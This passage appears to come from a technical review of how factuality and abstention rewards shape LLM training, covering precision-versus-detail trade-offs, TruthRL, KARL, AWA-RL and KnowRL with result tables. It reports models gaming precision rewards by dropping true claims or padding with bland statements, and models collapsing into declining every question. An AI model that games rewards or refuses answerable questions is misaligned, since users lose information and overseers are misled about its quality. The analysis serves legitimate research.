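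Dymetman's explanation is that a real network usually cannot represent the ideal mixture exactly, so training has to settle for an approximation. In the five-answer example, one candidate stays close to the ideal mixture but gives an invalid answer 7% of the time. Another gives an invalid answer only 2% of the time, but it gives answer 3 in 88% of cases and has almost stopped giving the other valid answers. When $\beta$ is below about 0.064, the objective prefers the second candidate, because a weaker penalty lets a small gain in validity outweigh a large loss of variety. Dymetman relies on mathematics and toy examples and is concerned with variety in reasoning models, but the same pressure would favour a short reply that nearly always passes over a mixture of fuller ones that sometimes fail.

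A judge of relevance can make a graded reward workable, but the comparison with VeriScore can't show that a binary reward is better than a graded reward combined with such a judge. Tong Chen and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, so their baseline is closer to the precision-only version in the earlier Meta experiments, which lost most of its comparisons, than to the version that won 54.4% of them.

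*Only Say What You Know* comes closer to that comparison. Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft used both rewards as baselines for a method of their own, and their graded reward included the detail and relevance terms. They report F1@K, which counts completeness as well as precision, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Start | Three-part reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
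| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards produced scores within a point of each other on every model. Both helped Llama considerably and did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. On biographies, the binary reward moved Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 40.1. If the model had again dropped more than half of its claims and kept nearly all the correct ones, that score would have risen clearly at any usual value of $K$. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the training questions and settings may have differed from the original ones. But it suggests that whether a model selectively removes errors depends on more than the form of the reward.

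## Why does rewarding precision cost detail, and what has been done about it?

Precision is an average, and one way to raise an average is to drop the items that pull it down. Suppose an answer has $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and the model could add one more claim that is true with probability $p$. The expected precision is then $(S+p)/(T+1)$, and

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1}>\frac{S}{T}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{S}{T}$$

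A new claim therefore raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. For example, adding a claim that is 90% likely to be true raises expected precision from 0.800 to 0.802 if 40 of the answer's 50 existing claims are supported, but lowers it from 0.950 to 0.948 if 19 of 20 are. This threshold rises as the model becomes more accurate, so a model that is 95% accurate scores higher by leaving out claims it is 90% sure of. In the extreme case, the model scores highest by stating only the claim it is most certain of.

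The same inequality also explains the padding seen in online training, since a bland general statement that is almost certainly true clears any bar.

### Two answers under a graded reward

Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward, without its relevance term, is $S/(T+1)+\lambda\log(1+S)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term slightly favours more claims at the same precision, as Amatya and colleagues point out, but going from 20 claims to 21 at a precision of 0.95 raises that term by only 0.002.

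The table shows scores, calculated with natural logarithms, for the two answers used earlier to illustrate F1@K. Answer A has 40 supported claims out of 50, and answer B has 19 out of 20.

| $\lambda$ | Answer A (40 of 50) | Answer B (19 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | **0.905** |
| 0.01 | 0.821 | **0.935** |
| 0.1 | 1.156 | **1.204** |
| 0.2 | **1.527** | 1.504 |

The two scores are equal when

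$$\lambda=\frac{19/21-40/51}{\ln 41-\ln 20}\approx 0.168$$

so the shorter answer wins until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.17. The researchers tried 0.01 and 0.1, both below that point. The relevance bonus of 0.1 would not always reverse the order either. If only A earned it, B would still win at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.01$, though not at $\lambda=0.1$.

An added claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above a threshold, which the detail term lowers. For answer B, the threshold is 0.90 at $\lambda=0$ and falls only to 0.82 at $\lambda=0.1$. A larger $\lambda$ would lower it further but would also reward padding more.

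### All-or-nothing rewards

A reward that requires every claim to be true removes the incentive to pad, but it strengthens the incentive to be brief. If each claim is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a response with 50 claims is entirely true 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$), and one with 20 claims 82% of the time. At 95% reliability, these figures fall to 8% and 36%. Each additional claim multiplies the chance of success by the probability that it is true, so adding an uncertain claim can never raise the expected reward.

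In practice, the pressure is weaker than the calculation implies, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, leaving more long answers free of errors. Tong Chen and colleagues' binary reward also doesn't penalize unsupported claims unless a retrieved document contradicts them. Even so, *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) argues that all-or-nothing conditions can suppress the checklist-style content that long answers need.

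### Matching the length of training pairs

More accurate answers are often shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained offline with DPO may simply learn to prefer short answers. To prevent this, developers can choose pairs of answers that are about equally long. Xilun Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They found suitable pairs for about 3,700 of their 4,000 questions.

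The DPO model preserved detail, making slightly more supported claims than the starting model on average and fewer on only two of the six benchmarks. It still lost most of its comparisons. Matching controls how much a model writes, but not whether the content is relevant. The researchers say that matching helped but give no results for unmatched pairs, so how much it helped is unknown.

### Paying for more claims

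In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw answers lose detail during online training. They trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on a mix of short questions and questions that need long answers. A long answer scored 1 if a judge model found every claim supported by a reference text, and 0 otherwise. The judge then subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for thin content.

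That last penalty is small compared with the pressure towards brevity. In the example with 99% reliable claims, the chance of full reward is 0.21 higher for an answer with 20 claims than for one with 50. The shorter answer would still have a slightly higher expected reward even if it received the whole penalty and the longer one received none. Wang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which Tong Chen and colleagues had needed to keep answers informative.

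Multiplying the reported number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims. The table gives averages per answer before and after training, which show what the models dropped.

| Test | Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
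| | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

On the first two tests, supported claims made up 71% to 80% of the net loss. On biographies, almost all the lost claims were unsupported, and Qwen3-4B gained correct claims. Much of this difference comes from the models' initial accuracy. They were already 84% to 90% accurate on the first two tests, so there was little false material to remove, whereas 71% to 81% of their biographical claims were wrong.

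The biography result also depends on having the judge check a summary of the model's reasoning as well as its answer. When the judge checked only the answer, Qwen3-4B's correct biographical claims fell from 4.8 to 2.7.

Wang and colleagues described the short answers as reward hacking and tried two other incentives. In the first, a judge instructed to ignore accuracy compared each new answer with the original model's and gave the new one a point if it was more informative. The number of claims barely increased. The researchers suspect that, despite the instruction, the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.

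The second incentive was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original, up to a maximum of 1. Answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the versions on all three tests. One likely reason is that the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. A single error reduces an answer's accuracy reward to 0, so further false claims can raise the ratio without lowering the accuracy reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither incentive fully solved the problem and that the choice depends on whether an application needs accuracy or detail more.

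### Rewarding specific facts

A reward for the number of claims pays equally for central facts and trivia. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward a model for including particular facts that it has shown it can state. They prepare a checklist for each training question:

1. The model answers the question eight times, with a high degree of randomness.
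2. A second model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. A verifier compares each claim with ten Wikipedia documents.
4. The supported claims form the checklist, after the removal of duplicates and unimportant items.

During training, another model marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The recall reward is the share of consistent items:

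$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}}+N_{\text{contradictory}}+N_{\text{missing}}}$$

A second reward measures accuracy on only the items the answer addresses. A third covers everything else the model writes, using a small network trained on the verified and refuted claims to estimate how likely each claim is to be true without searching for evidence. This reward is the average of the estimates, so on its own it has the same problem as precision. Adding a claim lowers the reward if the claim's estimate is below the current average, and this threshold rises as the average rises.

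The checklist lowers that threshold for the facts on it. Suppose the list has 20 items and an answer makes 20 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.95. If truthfulness has twice the weight of recall, adding a listed fact raises the expected reward once the fact is about 62% likely to be true, while an unlisted claim still has to be more than 95% likely. The second reward raises the figure for listed facts somewhat. Padding the answer with general truths does not increase the recall score.

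Li and colleagues varied the three weights when training Qwen2.5-14B from its pre-trained version. Precision and recall in the table are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Factory is the source of the difficult questions in the Meta study.

| Weights (recall, checklist accuracy, truthfulness) | Precision | Recall at $K=32$ | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
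| Starting model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 49.0% | 69.5% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9% | 43.4% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

In Li and colleagues' results, precision rose by almost 13 points from the second row of their table to the fourth, and recall didn't fall. The large loss of recall came when they removed the recall reward. These results look better than the steady trade-off they describe, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall.

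The very high win rates came against a weak opponent, a pre-trained model that had seen only ten example answers. A harder test started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot. On LongFact, its recall at $K=64$ rose from 41.2% to 68.6% and its precision from 78.8% to 80.8%. But its answers also became much longer, so these averages imply that unsupported claims rose from about 7 to at least 10 per answer. The judge preferred the new answers 97.6% of the time, but model judges often prefer detail whether or not it is correct.

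The study also includes a second test of paying for claims, with a more encouraging result. The starting point was a version of Qwen2.5-14B that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on LongFact:

| Training | Precision | Recall at $K=64$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0% | 40.3% | – |
| FActScore reward | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
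| Checklist method | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% |

Rewarding the number of claims produced most of the gain in recall with almost no loss of precision, whereas the same idea had failed for Wang and colleagues. One difference is that FActScore gives partial credit, so each additional error still lowers the reward. The checklist beat the simple count by about three points of precision and nine points of win rate, which suggests that choosing which facts to count matters, but less than counting them at all.

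The checklist can only contain facts that the model stated in one of its eight attempts and that Wikipedia supports, so the method cannot teach new facts. Li and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. Preparing the checklists took about 20 hours, but computing the rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

### Stating uncertainty instead of deleting the claim

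All of these rewards treat a claim as either present or absent, but a writer can also include a doubtful claim and say how doubtful it is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to do this. The model wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared, such as 90% for a claim found in nine of ten paragraphs. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs itself.

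In the second stage, the researchers used PPO with a reward based on what a reader could learn. A simulated reader sees the paragraph, then a related question, and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct one:

$$r=\log f(x,z)_y$$

where $z$ is the paragraph, $x$ the question, $y$ the correct answer and $f$ the reader's forecast.

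On average, this reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true probability. Suppose a model is 60% sure of one diagnosis and 40% sure of another. If it states those figures and the reader adopts them, the expected reward is −0.67. If it claims to be 99% sure of the first, the expected reward is −1.85. If it says nothing and the reader gives the correct diagnosis a 10% chance, the reward is −2.30. Unlike precision, this reward favors stating an uncertain claim with honest confidence over leaving it out.

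Band and colleagues compared the calibrated model with one of the same size that they had also trained with reinforcement learning, but to give correct answers without stating its confidence. Readers of the calibrated model's paragraphs made forecasts that were about as accurate as those of the other model's readers, or more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy much better. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on scientific and biomedical questions.

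The method also carried over to biographies, which were not in the training data. The calibrated model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gives a 75% chance that he worked as a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and lists his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so stated uncertainty can still mislead if the correct answer isn't among the options.

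Even the version without reinforcement learning made more accurate claims in biographies than the comparison model. Band and colleagues attribute this to its less precise claims, which still count as correct. A score that counts correct claims therefore still rewards vagueness, even with calibration. The reader-based reward encourages vagueness less, because a vague paragraph doesn't help anyone answer a specific question.

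The results for human readers may also be optimistic. The researchers told these readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the model's statements were plain percentages, which are easier to interpret than phrases such as "fairly sure".

### Keeping doubtful claims in the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* combines calibration with deletion. In its method, Calibration-Aware Generation, a reasoning model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable. It then bases its answer on the reliable steps and omits or softens the rest.

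To create training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to calculate the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, and labelled a step reliable if its share reached a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer to match the labels, without adding information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The researchers trained the model on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, and could then use a larger model to train smaller ones further.

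The paper justifies the threshold with a simple calculation. If a true claim is worth $u_1$ to the reader and a false one costs $u_2$, a model should include a claim when its probability of being true is at least

$$\tau^*=\frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

This bar does not depend on how accurate the rest of the answer is. It is 0.5 if a false claim does as much harm as a true claim does good, and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the good.

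The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1@K, between 0.4 and 0.5, without measuring those costs. A value near that range follows from how the metric is calculated. Below the cap on recall, adding a claim raises F1@K whenever $p$ exceeds half the current score, or about 0.37 for an answer scoring 73%. The threshold therefore reflects the metric rather than any particular reader's needs.

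For its comparison with the three-part and binary online rewards, the paper also gives separate figures for precision and recall, which show differences hidden by the combined F1@K scores. The table gives their averages over five benchmarks, in per cent, with precision first. The last column shows the method without further training from a larger model.

| Model | Start | Three-part reward | Binary reward | Calibration-Aware Generation |
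|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

Calibration-Aware Generation raised precision by 7 to 11 points on every model. It lowered recall by 1 to 6 points on the three Qwen models, but further training from a larger model recovered more than half of the loss on the two smaller Qwen models. The online rewards barely changed precision, and on Llama they improved only recall. A reward for accuracy might be expected to do the opposite, and the Meta researchers had reported a 23-point gain in precision. The comparison favours Calibration-Aware Generation in one respect, because GPT-5 both rewrote its training answers and ran the final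 evaluation.

The answers may have lost content even though recall changed little. The final answers of the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter. Recall is capped at $K$ supported claims, so an answer with twice that many could lose half of them without lowering its recall. If the number of claims in Qwen3-14B's answers fell in proportion to their length, more than half of the supported claims disappeared while average recall fell by about one point. The published figures don't show whether that happened.

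### Is lost detail a fault?

A shorter answer can serve the reader better. Readers usually can't tell which claims in a fluent answer are false, so removing errors makes the rest more trustworthy, and anyone who wants more detail can ask for it. This argument is strongest where the starting model was mostly wrong. In Qwen3-8B's biographies, for example, the binary reward removed over half the claims but almost none of the correct ones.

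The argument against leaving out less certain claims is that readers can't see what is missing. A patient who gets three certain facts about a drug may never learn of a fourth with an 85% chance of being true by the model's estimate, though it might have been worth asking a doctor about. On LongFact, most of the claims that Wang and colleagues' models dropped were supported, so the higher precision there came with a real loss of information.

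Whether answer B is better than answer A depends on the reader. B has 21 fewer supported claims and 9 fewer unsupported ones, so it is better only if a false claim does more than about 2.3 times (21/9) as much harm as a true claim does good. That may well be the case for someone checking a dose of medicine, but not for someone collecting ideas for an essay. Training on FLAME's factuality pairs led to a similar trade-off on biographies, with roughly one correct claim lost for every two errors avoided.

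One response is to let users choose how much precision they want. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral 7B to accept a requested level of confidence in the prompt. They built the training answers by deleting the model's least confident claims until the rest reached the required precision. When users asked for complete accuracy, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies contained no detected error, compared with none before training. When they asked for 90%, only 12.6% of answers complied. Training helped, but the model doesn't follow the requested level reliably enough for users to depend on it.

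To find out whether a model dropped errors or true information, researchers need the uncapped average numbers of supported and unsupported claims before and after training. Precision and capped recall can stay high while true claims disappear, and a win rate reflects style as well as content. Even uncapped counts show only the net change, so a model that replaces 15 specific facts with 15 generalities will seem to have lost nothing. A checklist of facts that the starting model could state, like the one Li and colleagues use for training, would reveal that substitution.

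Band and colleagues' forecasting test comes closest to measuring what readers lose. Researchers could give one group of readers the original answers and another group the shortened ones, then ask both the same questions about the topic. If readers of the shortened answers do as well, the missing detail was false, redundant or unimportant for those questions. If they do worse, the training removed something they could have used.

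## What happens when a model is rewarded for saying that it does not know?

A model can omit claims it doubts from a long answer, but it usually has to either answer a short question or decline. Researchers who want a model to decline at the right times have to choose rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

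### The break-even rule

Suppose that a correct answer earns $c$, a wrong one $-w$ and an abstention $u$. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $pc-(1-p)w$ on average. This is more than $u$ when

$$p>\frac{u+w}{c+w}$$

Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves this threshold unchanged. The threshold for including a doubtful claim in a long answer, $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$, is the special case in which leaving the claim out gives a reward of zero.

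*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2, 1 and −1 points for the same outcomes, which raises the threshold to two-thirds. It also rewards correct formatting and the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a reference text supports. These extra rewards don't affect the threshold if they are the same whether the model answers or abstains.

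| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL (correctness term) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Abstaining pays as much as being right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The last row describes Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward on a short question, if the verifier catches every error. Answering never earns more than declining, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. With a small $\beta$, the ideal result keeps the starting model's ratio of correct answers to abstentions, just as it preserves the mix of error-free long answers. If the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and declines 10%, the ideal result is 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions. If it is correct only 1% of the time and declines 10%, the result is 9% correct answers and 91% abstentions.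 How often the trained model abstains would therefore depend both on what it knows and on how readily it declined before training.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by four researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, examines the case in the first row of the table, where errors and abstentions both score zero. A model graded this way loses nothing by guessing, however unsure it is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,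 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same case.

Pre-training leaves a model with many questions it can't answer reliably. A birthday, for example, follows no pattern that a model could learn from other people's birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a pre-trained model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In its post about the paper, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

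The paper proposes changing how established benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds $t$. Scoring would follow the penalised scheme suggested for SimpleQA, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, so that answering breaks even at a confidence of exactly $t$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets one model do well under both strict and lenient scoring, whereas an unstated threshold favours whichever model happens to match it.

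One objection is that an incentive to guess doesn't prove that the incentive caused the guessing. The paper contains no experiment in which changing a benchmark's scoring led developers to produce models that guess less. It also acknowledges that the three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is, and that a model can also express doubt by hedging, omitting details or asking a question. In addition, a model can follow a confidence threshold only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Experiments with rewards for abstaining test whether training can teach models to make this estimate.

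### TruthRL: separating errors from abstentions

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and a KL penalty on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which puts the break-even point at zero.

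The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentages of correct, wrong and declined questions.

| Model | Starting model | Abstention scored as an error | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
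| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

When the reward scored an abstention the same as an error, the models almost stopped abstaining, as the break-even rule predicts. TruthRL's reward cut errors by well over half in every case. The number of correct answers fell slightly in three cases and rose in one, Llama with documents. Compared with the first reward, TruthRL's led to about 6 to 10 fewer correct answers and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

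The Llama model trained with TruthRL also abstained mostly on hard questions. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the questions and got 15.5% wrong, while the model that earned nothing by declining got nearly all of them wrong. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, the TruthRL model declined only 2.7% of problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Supervised training on "I don't know" labels led the same starting model to decline 91.3% of the mathematics problems.

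Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 made the model decline another 9.7% of questions and lowered its share of correct answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the extra abstentions therefore replaced correct answers. This fits the rule well, since the model should newly decline questions it has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers, below the expected 25% to 50%, so the model did not follow the rule exactly.

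The researchers conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance. But they measure balance as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the average TruthRL reward. A developer who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a correct one is good would want the model to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

### How a model can get stuck declining everything

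The same reward can also fail badly. In *KARL*, a study from April 2026, Gao, Huang and colleagues trained the same two models on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Early in training with TruthRL's reward, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers fell. With batches of 64, the model soon declined every question. At that point all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so learning stops.

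Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the groups that GRPO samples. Among groups that mixed abstentions with other outcomes, most had only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, abstaining always gets a positive advantage. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the reward hardly matters. One abstention among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it scores 1 point more than an error or 0.05 points more. "I don't know" is also the same reply to every question, so a habit learned on hard questions can easily spread to ones the model could have answered.

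KARL changes the reward according to what the model can currently do. If at least one of the answers sampled for a question is correct, correct answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a related idea, rewarding abstention on questions that the starting model had failed 256 times out of 256. This did not improve on their simpler reward, perhaps because they chose the questions before training and did not update the choice as the model changed.

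KARL's reward also implies a break-even point. Suppose that $k$ of the other answers in a group are attempts, each with probability $p$ of being right. Attempting an answer then earns more than abstaining when

$$p>(1-p)^k$$

The threshold is about 20% when seven other attempts give an answer and 50% when only one does; when none do, abstaining is always the better choice. The reward therefore pushes a model that already declines often to decline even more. This may be why training with KARL's reward alone produced fewer correct answers than the starting model (36.0% compared with 38.7%).

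Gao and colleagues avoid this by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's reward, and the other half are scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so that groups without a correct answer have no effect. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. The first stage needs the mixture because when it used only the accuracy reward, the model stopped declining altogether and never started again, since training cannot reinforce a reply that the model no longer gives.

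The next table again shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions that the models did not train on.

| Training | Llama, Natural Questions | Qwen, Natural Questions | Llama, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 |
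| TruthRL reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |

KARL kept many more correct answers than TruthRL's reward, but it also made more errors. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, KARL scores higher in both Llama comparisons but lower on Qwen, with 2.1 (26.3 minus 24.2) against 6.8 for TruthRL's reward. Gao and colleagues use a different score, which penalises frequent abstention more heavily and ranks KARL first in all three comparisons.

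### Search agents

A model with a search engine can often find an answer it doesn't know, so if it abstains too early, it may miss one it could have found. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions that require several pieces of information by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, an error 0 and an abstention a fixed amount $r$, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above $r$.

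When Zhang and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from the chatbot, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the model to decline 99.9% of questions. With no reward for abstaining, the same model learned to answer 49.3% of questions correctly, which would earn almost ten times as much reward as declining them all at 0.05 each. The researchers point out that declining is much easier than a search with several steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is another possible explanation.

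A model first taught to search with 5,000 examples from a stronger model did not collapse, but it answered fewer questions correctly as $r$ rose. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data was no more reliable. When they made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch declined to answer 52.2% of the test questions, while the model already taught to search declined 1.8%.

The researchers' own method, AWA-RL, sets a separate reward for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, and call this share $p$. Declining then earns about

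$$1-p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=1$ answering pays if $p$ is above 50%, and at $\gamma=0.2$ it pays if $p$ is above about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward whenever the model declines more of a batch than these estimates imply, and raises it when the model declines fewer.

These are the averages over three benchmarks for the model that had already learned to search:

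| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma=0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma=1$ | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

At $\gamma=0.2$, AWA-RL made about as many errors as the fixed reward but gave four points more correct answers. It also prevented the collapse in the model trained from scratch, which declined 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.2 because it did best on these same benchmarks, so its advantage may be smaller on others. They also warn that tying abstention to past success could make a model decline more often on subjects it handles badly, such as minority cultures and low-resource languages.

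Abstention can also be useful during training even if the finished system never abstains. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, divide the work between a searcher and a generator that writes the answer. The generator earns a point for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient or for abstaining when it isn't. The searcher earns a point only if its evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain.

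This reward also favours abstaining when the generator is weak. If the generator answers correctly 60% of the time given sufficient evidence, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the evidence is more than 62.5% likely to be sufficient. To counter this, the researchers train the generator to answer from sufficient evidence mixed with irrelevant documents. With abstention switched off for the final test, their system answered 47.2% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for the best alternatives using the same model, Qwen3-8B.

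### KnowRL and the attempt to reproduce it

Among the methods above that favour a confident answer over an abstention, KnowRL has the highest break-even point, and Ren and colleagues applied it to models that know few of the answers. Their starting model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, answered 5 of 300 SimpleQA questions correctly, answered 234 wrongly and refused 61. After training, it still answered 5 correctly, but it answered 173 wrongly and refused 122, so all of the improvement came from turning errors into refusals.

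Rewarding refusals encourages a model to decline questions that it is unlikely to answer correctly. If the model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly, an attempt earns −0.94 on average and a refusal earns 1. When Ren and colleagues scored refusals at −1 instead, the model declined more often early in training but then went back to guessing, and it ended with 78.7% wrong answers.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the training in 2026. The released code used ten times the paper's learning rate and a smaller adapter, the set of added weights that training adjusts. The code also left the opening marker off the model's reasoning before checking its facts, which cut the facts extracted per response from 11.8 to 5.3. The researchers ran five versions. The table shows how often the model refused during the first and last fifths of training.

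| Run | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Paper's settings, with initial supervised training | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Paper's settings, without it | 7.2% | 96.8% |
| Same, with the fact check repaired | 7.4% | 98.3% |
| Released settings, without initial supervised training | 65.2% | 100.0% |
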